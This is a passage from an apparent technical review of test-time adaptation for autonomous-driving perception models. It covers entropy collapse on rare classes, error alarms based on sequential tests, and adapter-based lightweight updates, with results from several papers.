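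A partial collapse is harder to notice and could be more dangerous on the road, because rare classes such as cyclists have little influence on the loss. Suppose a frame has a million pixels, 500 of which show a cyclist whom the model recognises with certainty. If an update leaves the model completely undecided between "cyclist" and "background" for those pixels, their total entropy rises by 500 × ln 2, or about 347 nats. If the same update lowers the entropy of every other pixel by 0.001 nats, their total falls by about 1,000 nats, so the loss improves even though the model can no longer tell the cyclist from the background.

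Mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual segmentation score, can hide this too. Cityscapes has 19 classes, so if the score for cyclists drops from 50 to 0, mIoU falls by only 2.6 points. A gain of three points in each of the other classes raises it by 2.8. Developers therefore need to check the score for each class separately.

Some methods add a loss that encourages a model to predict all classes equally often. One of these, SLR, still fell to 0.7% accuracy on the hard stream from Press and colleagues, where random guessing would give 0.1%. Equal prediction is also the wrong goal for driving. A motorway has no cyclists, for example, so any cyclists a model had to predict there would be false detections.

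Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Reshaping the Online Data Buffering and Organizing Mechanism for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, instead try to preserve the relations between classes. They represent each class by the average of its features and calculate how similar every pair of classes is. In the source model, cyclists might be fairly similar to pedestrians (0.8) and very different from road (0.1). If s is the list of these similarities in the source model and s′ the same list in the adapted model, the extra loss is

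loss = −Σ s × s′ / (√Σs² × √Σs′²)

The loss rises if adaptation makes cyclists look more like road, but not if all the classes move together, as they might in fog. The method estimates s′ from a buffer, a small store of recent images with their pseudo-labels. The buffer accepts only images with low entropy, and once it is full, new images replace the ones with the highest entropy. Training on the stored images again is also meant to limit error accumulation. Zhu and colleagues report improvements on four datasets covering segmentation and classification.

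This buffer may do little to protect the classes that need it most. If a model is usually unsure about cyclists, images of them are less likely to enter the buffer and more likely to be replaced. If none remain, the method has no current estimate of how cyclists relate to other classes.

### Consecutive frames that resemble each other

Most of the long tests above change the corruption gradually but draw the images at random. On the road, consecutive frames also show nearly the same content. If a car waits behind a red bus for a minute, a camera recording ten frames per second delivers 600 nearly identical images. DUA would adjust its statistics to the bus, and Tent would update on 600 frames that together contain very little information.

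A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a series is worth when each value has a correlation of ρ with the one before and the correlation fades steadily over time:

effective number = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

If the correlation between consecutive frames is 0.95, 600 frames provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. A larger batch doesn't solve this if its frames all come from the same few seconds.

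A buffer can help by mixing current frames with older ones. But the buffer of Zhu and colleagues selects images by their entropy, without checking how similar they are. If the model recognises the bus with high confidence, nearly identical pictures of it could fill the buffer and displace images of other streets. Storing a frame only after the car has travelled a certain distance would avoid this, but would also slow adaptation.

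Someone could also manipulate the stream deliberately so that the updates make the model worse.

### Confidence, disagreement and estimated accuracy

A vehicle can monitor quantities that usually change when errors become more frequent. The simplest is the model's average confidence. If it was 0.9 in tests and has fallen to 0.6 on the road, something has probably gone wrong.

Adaptation weakens this signal because methods like Tent raise confidence by design. In one experiment, Schirmer and colleagues used the model's uncertainty, one minus its highest class probability, as a direct estimate of its error. On photographs with increasing noise, an alarm based on this estimate missed the rise in error in all but one case. It also went off on undamaged photographs when the model was adapting with CoTTA, although the error was within the limit.

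A sharp increase in the size of the network's weights is also a warning sign, but it comes late. Entropy minimisation can raise confidence just by making weights larger. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying its logits by 5.4 changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 without changing any decision. Press and colleagues observed that weights grew throughout adaptation, but the sharp increase came only after accuracy had collapsed.

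Disagreement between a network's predictions on the same image can be used to estimate its accuracy. For example, each image can be run through the network several times, with some of the network's internal units randomly switched off each time. If two runs give different answers for 12% of images, the estimated error is 12%. The theory behind this estimate assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8, but adaptation can destroy calibration without any visible sign.

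Both runs can also make the same error. If a camera has tipped, they will place a distant car at the same wrong position, so the disagreement will be close to zero.

### Statistical tests that raise an alarm

A system that estimates its error also needs a rule for when to act on the estimate. Suppose software checks once per second whether the error has risen, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 100 seconds would be over 99%. A sequential test avoids this by using bounds that hold simultaneously at all times, however often the software checks.

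The method of Schirmer and colleagues builds on such tests. It monitors the risk, which here means the expected error rate, averaged over all the models that adaptation has produced since the start of the stream. The alarm condition is

L > U + ε

L is a lower bound on the average error so far, U is an upper bound on the source model's error on data like its training data, and ε is the increase in error that the manufacturer will tolerate. In most of the experiments, ε was 5 percentage points and the probability of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

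Calculating L directly would require labels. The team replaces them with a count of uncertain predictions:

average error ≥ share of uncertain predictions on the road − share of predictions on source images that are uncertain but correct

Suppose 4% of the source model's predictions on labelled test images are uncertain but correct, and 30% of the adapted model's predictions on the road are uncertain. The formula then puts the adapted model's error at 26% or more. If U is 7% and the tolerance is 5 points, the limit is 12%, so the alarm goes off once there are enough images to rule out chance.

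The formula is valid only if, on average, the share of predictions on the road that are uncertain but correct is no larger than the same share on source images plus the share of predictions on the road that are confident but wrong. Checking this assumption requires labels from the road. In the experiments, where labels were available, the assumption held most of the time for adapted models.

The threshold for counting a prediction as uncertain must also change as the model adapts, because Tent lowers the uncertainty of all predictions. After each update, the method runs the adapted model on a stored set of 1,000 labelled source images to set a new threshold.

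Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with four adaptation methods on severely noisy photographs, and it went off within 25 batches of 32 images every time. It did not go off on undamaged photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but remained below the limit. It also detected the deliberately produced collapse soon after it began. But when adaptation changed only the network's last layer, the alarm failed under severe noise until the team replaced uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and those typical of the nearest class.

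### The same tests on a driving stream

None of these experiments used driving data, and several of the assumptions are poorly suited to a moving car. The guarantee requires independent observations. If 600 frames recorded behind a bus carry as much information as about 15 independent ones, the margin for chance should be about six times wider than the one the test uses. False alarms could then be far more frequent than the guaranteed 20%. Using only one frame every few seconds would reduce the correlation between frames but delay the alarm.

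The 20% limit also applies to each stream separately, so a fleet of 1,000 cars that each run one such test could average up to 200 false alarms even if nothing is wrong with any model.

Missed alarms are the more serious problem because the guarantee doesn't cover them. If a camera tips slightly, the model may put distant cars in the wrong places with its usual confidence. In the example above, perhaps 9% of predictions would be uncertain, just as they were on the test images. The formula would then show only that the error is at least 5%, which is true even if the actual error is 40%. The alarm wouldn't go off, even though all the assumptions hold.

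Fog can cause the opposite mistake, a false alarm. A model may become uncertain about many objects that it still classifies correctly. If those cases increase more than confident errors do, the assumption fails and the alarm can go off.

Averaging since the start of the stream also delays detection. Suppose a model's error is 5% during an hour of clear weather, then rises to 40% when the car drives into fog. Even if the software knew every error, the average would take 15 minutes to pass the 12% limit. Restarting the test before each trip, or whenever the weather changes, would shorten the delay, but each new test has its own chance of a false alarm.

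Even the fast detections in the experiments would be slow on the road. One camera recording ten frames per second takes 80 seconds to collect 25 batches of 32 images, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.1 kilometres in that time. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that such delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one, and suggest accepting more false alarms in exchange for faster detection.

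Recalibration adds computation. The 3D detector MonoFlex took 26 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, so running it on 1,000 stored images after every update would take 26 seconds. Using 100 images would take 2.6 seconds, and in the experiments this delayed the alarm only slightly. The software could also recalibrate less often, but the threshold would then be out of date for some updates.

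The method was built for classification, where every image gets a prediction. A detector that misses a pedestrian produces no box, and so no uncertainty to count. An average over all objects can also hide a failure to detect cyclists, just as mIoU can. A separate test for each class would help only with objects the model found.

An alarm compares the adapted model in fog with the source model in good conditions, so it doesn't show whether adaptation caused the problem. It may go off because the fog is dense, even while adaptation is helping, and it may fail to go off when the source model would now do better. Running both models side by side would show where they disagree, but not which is right. The acceptance test of Fang and colleagues compares the models before and after an update, but only by how well each predicts the car's own motion.

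How the vehicle should respond to an alarm therefore depends on the cause. If adaptation has damaged the model, restoring the source model solves the problem. If the fog has become too dense, restoring the source model could make perception worse, and the vehicle should slow down or stop. Since the alarm doesn't indicate which has happened, a cautious system would reduce speed before changing the model.

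## Lightweight updates: which parameters change

The loss determines the direction of an update, and engineers choose separately which parameters the update may change. CoTTA changes every weight in the network, while Tent changes only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. A lightweight update changes only a small share of the parameters, either some existing ones or a few new ones that engineers add while the original weights stay frozen.

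### What each form can express

A layer that turns 1,024 input features into 1,024 output features has a weight matrix W with 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 entries. A full update can change all of them.

Updating a normalisation layer's scales and shifts changes two numbers per feature. This can amplify, weaken or offset each feature, but it can't move information from one feature to another.

A low-rank adapter can. It leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

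output = (W + BA)x

At rank 4, A has 4 rows of 1,024 numbers and B has 1,024 rows of 4, so the adapter has 8,192 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W. A computes four weighted sums of the input features, and B determines how much of each sum goes to each output.

Suppose darkness weakens a feature that responds to a pedestrian's outline, but a feature that responds to reflective clothing still works. In one frame, the outline feature is 1 and the clothing feature is 2. A rank-1 adapter can add half of the clothing feature to the outline feature, which raises it to 2. Doubling the outline feature's scale would also give 2. But in a frame where a lamp post produces an outline feature of 1 and a clothing feature of 0, the adapter leaves the outline feature at 1, while the doubled scale raises it to 2.

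Scales and shifts can make some changes that a low-rank adapter cannot. Rescaling all 1,024 features independently is generally a change of rank 1,024, which no rank-4 adapter can reproduce.

Bottleneck adapters insert a simple non-linear step between the two matrices:

output = block(x) + U × ReLU(Dx)

D reduces the number of features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and U expands the result again. Because of the zeros, a correction can apply to some inputs and not to others, whereas BA applies the same linear rule to every input.

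Prompts are extra learned vectors that a transformer processes together with the pieces of the image. The weights don't change, so prompts can affect the output only through the frozen attention layers, which can mix them into the features of every piece. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) describes FOA, an image-classification method that adapts prompts without computing gradients.

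The smallest form is a gate, a single number α that sets the strength of a correction trained beforehand:

output = Wx + α × BAx

Setting α to 0 turns the correction off, and setting it to 1 applies the correction at full strength. A gate can't produce any correction that B and A don't already contain.

| Form | Numbers to train | Compared with W |
|---|---|---|
| Full update | 1,048,576 | 100% |
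| Bottleneck adapter with 32 intermediate features | 65,536 | 6.25% |
| Ten prompts | 10,240 | 0.98% |
| Low-rank adapter, rank 4 | 8,192 | 0.78% |
| Scales and shifts | 2,048 | 0.20% |
| Gate | 1 | 0.0001% |

The shares in a whole network differ from these because one bottleneck adapter usually serves a block of several layers, and a network may need only one set of prompts. Designers can also limit an update by location instead of size. For example, CodeMerge, by Yang and colleagues, adapted only the part of a driving model that computes 3D boxes.

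### Adapters compared with full updates

*What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests bottleneck adapters on Faster R-CNN, a 2D detector. It uses two backbones, the part of the detector that extracts image features. One is ResNet50, a convolutional network, and the other is Swin-Tiny, a transformer. The adapters run in parallel with the backbone's blocks and have 0.21 million parameters for ResNet50 and 0.15 million for Swin-Tiny, or 0.89% and 0.54% of the backbone. Their up-projection matrix, U, starts at zero, so the adapters add nothing before the first update and the detector behaves exactly like the source model.

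The training signal is the difference between features on the road and features in training. Before release, the team calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the features over 2,000 training images. In use, a moving average tracks the current mean, with a weight of 1% for each new batch. Because the method assumes that the variance stays the same, the KL divergence between the two distributions reduces to

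loss = Σ (μ_road − μ_training)² / (2σ²)

The edge feature in the earlier fog example had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear weather. If its mean falls to 4, this shift adds 36/32, or about 1.1, to the loss.

A second part of the loss calculates the same difference for each class of object, using the detector's own predicted classes. Rare classes get more weight, according to ln(detections of the most frequent class / detections of this class) + 0.01. After 1,000 car detections and 10 bicycle detections, the weight is 0.01 for cars and 4.6 for bicycles. This counteracts the dominance of frequent classes, but a bicycle that the detector misses adds nothing to the loss.

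Yoo and colleagues ran the detectors on 15,300 simulated images from SHIFT, in the order cloudy, overcast, fog, rain, dawn, night and clear. The table gives mAP, out of 100, for the Swin-Tiny version. ActMAD also matches features to their training statistics, but both it and the EMA teacher update all parameters.

| Method | Fog | Dawn | Night | Clear, at the end | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
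| No adaptation | 23.1 | 26.9 | 39.5 | 45.9 | 38.5 |
| ActMAD | 21.4 | 19.0 | 32.0 | 44.8 | 35.5 |
| EMA teacher | 25.7 | 26.0 | 37.5 | 42.2 | 38.0 |
| Adapters | 32.2 | 30.4 | 39.9 | 44.3 | 40.4 |

The adapters gained less than two points on average because cloudy and overcast skies only slightly reduced the source model's performance. They gained nine points in fog but lost 1.6 points on the clear images at the end, so freezing the original weights did not fully prevent forgetting while the adapters were active.

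These methods differ in their losses as well as in the parameters they change. Yoo and colleagues therefore also used SHIFT to compare updating all the backbone's parameters, only the normalisation layers' scales and shifts, or only the adapters. Updating only the adapters gave the best accuracy and needed about 60% of the memory of full updating.

The loss mattered at least as much as the choice of parameters. With only the part of the loss that compares whole images, the Swin-Tiny adapters scored 36.6, below the unadapted detector's 38.5. Adding the part that compares object classes raised their score above the unadapted detector's.

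Making the adapters larger did not improve the score. Enlarging them from 0.08 million to 4.33 million parameters lowered it from 40.4 to 40.0, and from 23.2 to 21.3 on sequences where the weather changed gradually. So the adapters' advantage seems to come from where they sit and from keeping the original weights.

Other methods scored higher than the adapters in some tests. When the simulated weather went gradually from clear to rain and back, the EMA teacher scored 24.3 with Swin-Tiny, compared with 22.6 for the adapters. In gradual fog with ResNet50, DUA, which changes only the normalisation statistics, scored 22.5 and the adapters 20.9. But in the longer sequence of seven conditions, DUA averaged 27.3, well below the unadapted detector's 35.9, while the adapters averaged 38.7.

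The largest gain came on KITTI images with artificial weather. In snow, the Swin-Tiny detector's score at an overlap of 0.5 rose from 28.7 to 64.6.

### When an update is unnecessary

An hour of steady rain may not require an hour of updates. The rule of Yoo and colleagues for skipping them uses the first part of the loss, which measures the gap between current and training features. The method makes an update if either of two conditions holds:

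current gap / gap between two groups of training images > 1.1

current gap / recent average gap > 1.05

The first condition compares the road with the variation in the training data. The second detects a sudden change, using a recent average that moves by 1% with each new value.

Suppose two groups of training images have a gap of 0.10. In clear weather the current gap is 0.105, which is 1.05 times the training gap and 1.01 times the recent average of 0.104, so the method skips the update. When the car drives into fog, the gap jumps to 0.50 and the updates start. They stop once the adapters bring the gap back below 0.11 and it is no longer rising.

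Because the first condition uses a fixed reference, it can also respond to dusk, which the detector of Niloy and colleagues could miss.

On the seven SHIFT conditions, the rule cut the number of images used for updates from 15,300 to 6,100 with Swin-Tiny. The detector's speed rose from 11.2 to 20.0 images per second, compared with 27.5 without adaptation, and its score rose slightly, from 40.4 to 40.6. In gradual fog, the detector updated on only about a fifth of the images, and its score rose from 23.9 to 25.1. Yoo and colleagues suggest that updating on many similar frames had caused overfitting, which fits the example of the car waiting behind a red bus.

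Skipping updates saves the least computation in the weather where adaptation is most needed. In the KITTI test, which had 234 batches per condition, the Swin-Tiny detector made 36 updates in clear weather, 65 in rain, 224 in snow and 234 in fog. Engineers therefore have to provide enough computing power for an update on every batch, even if the average load is much lower.

The rule also doesn't check whether further updates help. If dense fog has removed the evidence the features depend on, the adapters may never close the gap, and the first condition would keep triggering updates. If the camera is only slightly tilted, the average features may hardly change, in which case the method would skip updates.

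### Mild and severe shifts

Later tests suggest that the same adapters are less effective when the shift is severe. In *CD-Buffer*, Song, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested the adapters on KITTI in artificial fog, using Faster R-CNN with ResNet50. They compared the adapters with ActMAD, with a method that switches off features the weather has disturbed, and with their own method, CD-Buffer. The table gives mAP at an overlap of 0.5 for different visibilities. The detector scored 85.8 in clear weather.

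| Method | 30 m | 50 m | 75 m | 150 m | 375 m | 750 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 12.4 | 21.3 | 30.8 | 50.5 | 69.6 | 74.7 |
| Adapters of Yoo and colleagues | 14.8 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 63.5 | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Switching off features | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.8 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| ActMAD (all parameters) | 28.3 | 39.7 | 50.0 | 60.2 | 65.6 | 68.1 |
| CD-Buffer | 33.0 | 44.8 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 78.6 |

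Full updating beat the adapters at visibilities up to 75 metres. The adapters did better in thinner fog, and at 375 metres and beyond full updating was worse than no adaptation. The two methods use different losses, so the number of updated parameters may not explain the whole difference, but the results cast doubt on whether adapters suffice for every shift. *Hybrid-TTA* (2025) switches between full and adapter updates, which makes sense if neither is best at every severity.

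CD-Buffer instead combines added modules with the removal of features. For each channel, meaning one feature at all positions in the image, it calculates D, the average difference between the current values and the training values. Each channel also has a learned score s. The loss contains the term

penalty = average over all channels of D × |s|

so a channel that the weather has changed strongly tends to lose its score. The method switches off the 5% of channels with the lowest scores in the network. After every update, each of them has a 5% chance of coming back, in case its removal was a mistake.

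At the same time, small added convolutions correct the channels, most strongly those with the lowest scores. In dense fog, a channel that normally responds to fine texture may contain mostly noise. Removing that channel keeps the noise out of later layers, and the added convolutions can replace it with a signal computed from other channels.

Song and colleagues argue that removal matters more in severe shifts and addition in mild ones. Their tests point in that direction, but the effects are small. At 30 metres of visibility, the score fell from 33.1 to 31.9 without removal and to 33.0 without the added modules. At 150 metres, it fell from 68.3 to 67.9 without removal and to 65.8 without the added modules. Removal or addition alone achieves most of the gain.

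In another of their tests, on Foggy Cityscapes, the unadapted detector scored 11.9. Applying the same procedure only to the normalisation layers lowered the score to 8.7, while using it with the added modules raised the score to 18.7. This agrees with Yoo and colleagues' finding that normalisation layers alone are a poor choice for detectors.

The methods differ less in lighter or real weather. In the two lighter grades of artificial rain, the adapters of Yoo and colleagues scored 73.2 and 74.3, slightly more than CD-Buffer's 71.4 and 73.0. On ACDC's real fog, snow, rain and night images, the average score was 10.0 without adaptation, 14.9 with the adapters and 15.6 with CD-Buffer. At night, CD-Buffer raised the score from 4.8 to 8.9. The source model scored only 24.8 even on clear Cityscapes images.

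Song and colleagues also repeated a sequence of fog at 50, 75 and 150 metres of visibility ten times, without resetting the models. In the densest fog, full updating with ActMAD fell from 42.1 in the first round to 34.2 in the tenth, while the adapters rose from 24.0 to 43.7. The adapters' slow start contradicts the claim of Yoo and colleagues that adapters adjust faster than a full network. The slow start may be partly due to the learning rate, which Song and colleagues set to a tenth of the original value after trying both values.

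Some of the adapters' gains also faded. At 150 metres of visibility, their score fell from 68.3 in the fifth round to 55.0 in the tenth. CD-Buffer fell from 68.0 to 63.5. A lighter version, which adds and removes features in only the first of ResNet50's four stages, fell from 70.2 to 68.5. It also had the highest average on ACDC, 16.1, so changing less of the network reduced accuracy only slightly here and sometimes improved it.

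### Learning from one frame at a time

Song and colleagues used batches of 16 images. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for batches of one, which suits a vehicle better but makes every estimate noisier. The method adds one parameter, φ, to each batch normalisation layer. Like the weight w in DUA, φ determines how much the current frame contributes to the stored statistics. DUA uses the same w for all layers and reduces it on a fixed schedule, whereas here each layer learns its own φ from the loss, starting at 0.00001. If φ stayed at that value and every frame had the same statistics, the stored mean would need about 69,000 frames to move halfway to the frames' mean, or nearly two hours at ten frames per second. After each update, the method recalculates the statistics for the current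 frame with the new φ and stores them for later frames.

The loss adds a second term to the entropy:

loss = entropy + (highest class probability − lowest class probability)

The second term grows as the model becomes more confident, so it partly counteracts the entropy term. The method then adapts in two stages. The first uses a very small learning rate. The second uses a rate ten times higher, but learns only from frames on which the current model's disagreement with the first-stage model is among the lowest 10% so far.

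The team tested this with BEVFormer on corrupted nuScenes images. The table gives the NDS, averaged over three severity levels. ReviseBN also mixes stored and current statistics, but it does not learn a separate weight for each layer.

| Method | Low light | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.321 | 0.480 |
| Tent | 0.207 | 0.332 |
| ReviseBN | 0.263 | 0.418 |
| Learned φ | 0.347 | 0.481 |

In fog, the method raised the unadapted score by only 0.001, but the other methods lowered it. The method helped more in snow, raising the score from 0.230 to 0.264, and with motion blur, from 0.333 to 0.379. With altered brightness, it lowered the score slightly, from 0.491 to 0.484.

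Tent's failure with single frames depends on the detector. On Sparse4D, another 3D detector, Tent raised the score under motion blur from 0.356 to 0.391, and the learned φ raised it to 0.404.

The largest gain on BEVFormer was 0.077, under the most severe motion blur. Liao and colleagues report this gain as a maximum improvement of about 8%. The published version, *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), uses a different loss and reports a maximum of about 10%.

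The method resets every φ to its starting value at the beginning of each new condition, which limits its use in a car. The car would need a separate way to detect when conditions change, such as Niloy and colleagues' detector.

### Corrections trained in advance

If engineers can anticipate roughly what a shift does to the features, they can train the correction before release and leave only its strength to be set afterward. Drift-TTA, by Sabour and colleagues, takes this approach and tests it on image classification. It trains rank-4 adapters so that a damaged copy of a photograph produces nearly the same features in each block as the clean original. This requires no labels. When no clean photographs are available, it damages an already damaged image further and trains the adapters to undo the additional damage.

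In use, the original weights and the adapters stay fixed, and only the gates change. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with about 86 million parameters, has 36 gates. For each batch, the method starts the gates at 1, adjusts them to lower the entropy, predicts that same batch, and then resets them to 1. Unlike Tent's gradient step, this update helps the frames that triggered it, but the prediction has to wait for it to finish.

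On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, accuracy was 61.6% without adaptation and 78.2% with Drift-TTA. The best competing method on this network, PEA, reached 75.7%. For each kind of damage, Sabour and colleagues trained a separate set of adapters on the 14 other kinds, so no set was tested on damage it had been trained on. But this gave Drift-TTA 15 sets of adapters, whereas its competitors used a single model.

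The team therefore also trained one set on all 15 kinds and tested it on four new ones.

| Method | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| PEA | 79.5 | 67.6 |
| Fixed adapters | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Adapters with adjustable gates | 83.4 | 68.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training before use. Adjusting the gates added nothing on CIFAR-100-C and one point on ImageNet-C. On the 15 standard corruptions in ImageNet-C, Drift-TTA reached 60.7%, compared with 55.5% without adaptation and 66.1% for FOA.

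Drift-TTA is probably more like broader training than like Tent, because it depends on engineers foreseeing a shift similar to the one that eventually occurs. The photographs in these tests each show one main object to classify. A driving detector also has to preserve positions and distances, which Drift-TTA may not do because it matches features averaged over the whole image.

### Memory, delay and batch size

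Cutting the number of trainable parameters by 99% cuts memory use by much less. To update an adapter early in the network, the software still has to send gradients back through the frozen layers after it, which requires storing many of their intermediate results. That is why the adapters of Yoo and colleagues still needed about 60% of the memory of full updating. Shrinking them from 4.33 million to 0.08 million parameters reduced peak memory by only about 7%. *EcoTTA* (2023) also aims to save memory. Song and colleagues describe it as adding a small parallel network to each block and leaving the original weights frozen.

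The table gives time and peak memory as multiples of the unadapted detector's. The time ratios come from tests by Song and colleagues, and the memory ratios come from tests by Yoo and colleagues on KITTI. Both groups used ResNet50.

| Method | What changes in use | Images per batch | Time per image | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA teacher | All parameters | 16 | – | 7.2 |
| ActMAD | All parameters | 16 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
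| Adapters of Yoo and colleagues | 0.21 million parameters | 4 or 16 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| CD-Buffer | Added modules, channel scores, scales and shifts | 16 | 4.7 | – |
| CD-Buffer, light version | The same, in one of four stages | 16 | 2.0 | – |
| Learned φ | One number per batch normalisation layer | 1 | – | – |
| Drift-TTA | 24 or 36 gates | 1 or more | – | – |

Updating fewer parameters doesn't always make adaptation faster. Song and colleagues found that the adapters took slightly longer per image than ActMAD, which updates all parameters. Yoo and colleagues found the adapters somewhat faster than ActMAD on SHIFT and about equally fast on KITTI. The adapters add operations to every prediction, and their loss requires calculations for each object, which can cancel out the time saved by updating fewer parameters.

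Six cameras on a car, each recording ten frames per second, produce 60 images per second. On the workstation graphics card that Song and colleagues used, the detector processed 73 images per second without adaptation, 31 with the adapters of Yoo and colleagues, 36 with the light version of CD-Buffer and 16 with the full version. Only the unadapted detector was fast enough for all six cameras. To use any of these adaptation methods, a car with that card would have to skip updates, adapt on only some of its cameras or process fewer frames.

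Six cameras also make it easier to fill a batch. One round of frames is enough for a batch of four, and three rounds, which span about 0.2 seconds, are enough for a batch of 16. But these images are far from independent. The moving averages that Yoo and colleagues use help with this because they combine data from many batches, though they also respond more slowly when the weather changes.

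## Whether a small update limits the risk

The safety argument for lightweight updates is that changing few parameters changes the model's behaviour only a little, so the model keeps the competence it had when the manufacturer tested it. If an update goes wrong anyway, the vehicle can restore the original weights from storage. On this argument, the remaining risk is tolerable.

Papers on adaptation usually state one or two of these steps and leave the others implied. The number of updated parameters is easy to confirm. The other steps depend on how the network uses its parameters, what it learns from the updates, and how soon the vehicle detects a mistake.

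### Counting the parameters

Yoo and colleagues report that their adapters make up at most 0.89% of the model. Jiang and colleagues update 0.72% of their lidar network. Fang and colleagues report updating 0.11% on average, although the counts they give work out to about 0.01%.

These shares are not always comparable. Jiang and colleagues list Tent as updating 100% of the parameters, but the published version updates less than 1%, so they either applied Tent to the whole network or made an error. Fang and colleagues count only scales and shifts, leaving out the optimiser's internal state and the averaged copy of the parameters, both of which influence later updates.

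A small update can also change parameters throughout the driving system. Of the 30,208 parameters that Fang and colleagues adapt in UniAD, 25,088 are in perception or shared layers and 5,120 are in the planning part.

### How a small change can flip a decision

Suppose a detector reports an obstacle when its score is above zero, and that a certain faint pattern in the image gives

score = 2.0γ − 2.1

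where γ is one of the network's normalisation scales. With γ = 1.0 the score is −0.1, and the detector reports nothing. With γ = 1.1 the score is 0.1, and it reports an obstacle. The network uses the same γ at every position in every frame, so the decision flips wherever the pattern occurs. If the pattern is the outline of a pedestrian in fog, the update has helped. If it is a wet patch of road, the car may now brake for every wet patch. Yet the update has changed one parameter out of UniAD's 132 million, less than a millionth of 1%.

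Limiting the size of each change helps more than limiting the number of changes, but small changes can add up. Suppose a score is the sum of 256 features that contribute 0.1 each, and an update moves every feature's scale by 0.005. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, it moves by 256 × 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.128, which is enough to flip the decision in the example. If the directions were random, the typical change would be only 0.008. But an optimiser adjusts the scales in a combination that lowers the loss, so their effects on the score tend to add up.

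To limit how much an update can change a model's behaviour, engineers would need to know how far the parameters can move and how strongly the outputs respond to those changes. The share of parameters updated doesn't measure either. Tent updates less than 1% of parameters, yet it did far worse than no adaptation on the long image streams.

Jiang and colleagues freeze the original network to protect what it has learned, but they acknowledge that the added prompts act on the whole scene. A wrong pseudo-label in one corner of a lidar scan can therefore alter predictions everywhere else, a problem they call "residual global sensitivity".

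There is also evidence that some small updates stay stable. *BOLT* (2026) adapts cooperative perception, in which a vehicle combines its own detector's output with data from another detector of a different design. On DAIR-V2X, a dataset from vehicles and roadside sensors, its average precision was between 67.0 and 67.4 across five shuffled orders of the test data. During adaptation, the score rose quickly and then stayed nearly level.

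But that curve would hide a late decline, because each point is computed over all the samples so far. If the score were 67 for the first 900 samples and 47 for the next 100, the running score would fall only to about 65. Shuffling the samples also breaks up the long sequences of similar frames that a vehicle encounters on the road.

### Stored competence and active competence

Yoo and colleagues credit the structure of their adapters with preserving what the detector has learned. The stored weights are preserved, since switching the adapters off restores the source model exactly. But while the adapters are on, the vehicle drives with the sum of the original network and the correction. In their test on simulated weather, the detector with active adapters ended 1.6 points below the source model on clear images.

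Sabour and colleagues start their low-rank adapters at zero, which gives a similar guarantee, because the model initially computes exactly what the frozen network computes. The guarantee holds only at the start of training, before release. When the vehicle begins to adapt, the adapters are already trained and their gates are set to 1, so even the first frame passes through a changed model.

The clearest evidence for freezing comes from *The Constant Eye*, in which Wang and colleagues tested planners on repainted driving scenes. The repainting lowered one planner's score by 2.2% when its vision network was frozen, and by 7.5% when the team had trained that network along with the rest of the planner.

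On the standard test of ordinary driving scenes, the fine-tuned version scored slightly higher, at 86.8 compared with 86.4, so a manufacturer that looked only at that test would have picked the less robust model.

All of this training was offline, with correct labels, so it doesn't test an adapter that learns on the road from its own predictions. The team froze only the vision network and trained a new module and the whole planning part on top of it, far more than a lightweight update would change.

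Two other offline studies suggest the same. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined vision-language models, which combine image recognition with text and are increasingly fine-tuned for driving. The team collected 1,000 images of rare scenes and asked each model to name the important objects. A separate language model scored the answers, giving 1 point for each object clearly recognised, 0.5 for a vague mention and 0 for a miss. In one example, a fine-tuned driving model missed kerbs and rocks that its base model had recognised.

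Fine-tuning all the weights caused severe forgetting when the scenes differed from the training data. Freezing some layers or using low-rank adapters reduced the forgetting, but the models learned the driving tasks less well. Mao and colleagues therefore left the original weights unchanged, and their method chooses between sets of prompts based on cues such as visibility and traffic density.

*RCG* (2025) reports that fully fine-tuning a driving-behaviour model on a small dataset quickly led to memorisation and poorer generalisation, so its developers trained only a low-rank adapter. Small updates seem to preserve more of a model's existing abilities but limit what it can learn. However, freezing the rest of the network does not correct a wrong training signal, such as when a tipped camera makes every car appear too far away.

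### P²-TTA, an update with limits and a test

Fang and colleagues don't rely on smallness alone. Their method, P²-TTA, also limits the size of each change and tests it before the vehicle uses it. It minimises a joint loss:

loss = average entropy of the perception outputs + λ × |predicted position − actual position|²

The entropy term covers yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a detected object is a car. The positions are the car's own, and the prediction comes from the previous frame. The weight λ is 1.

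Suppose one scale is 1.003 and its moving average is 1.000. The optimiser's update would raise the scale to 1.013, but the method clips it to 1.005 because no parameter may be more than 0.005 from its average. The method then reruns the previous frame with the updated parameters. If the position error falls from 0.40 to 0.38 metres, it keeps the update, and the average moves a fifth of the way towards the new value, to 1.001. If the error rises to 0.41 metres, it restores 1.003 and the optimiser's earlier state, and the average moves to 1.0006.

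The average is an EMA teacher, but it is used only as the centre of the range in which the parameters may move, not to produce pseudo-labels.

The table shows results on nuScenes at the highest of five severity levels, except for the last row, which uses the middle level. The path error is the average distance between the planned and recorded paths. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit something. On clean images, UniAD's path error is 0.94 metres and its collision rate is 0.29%.

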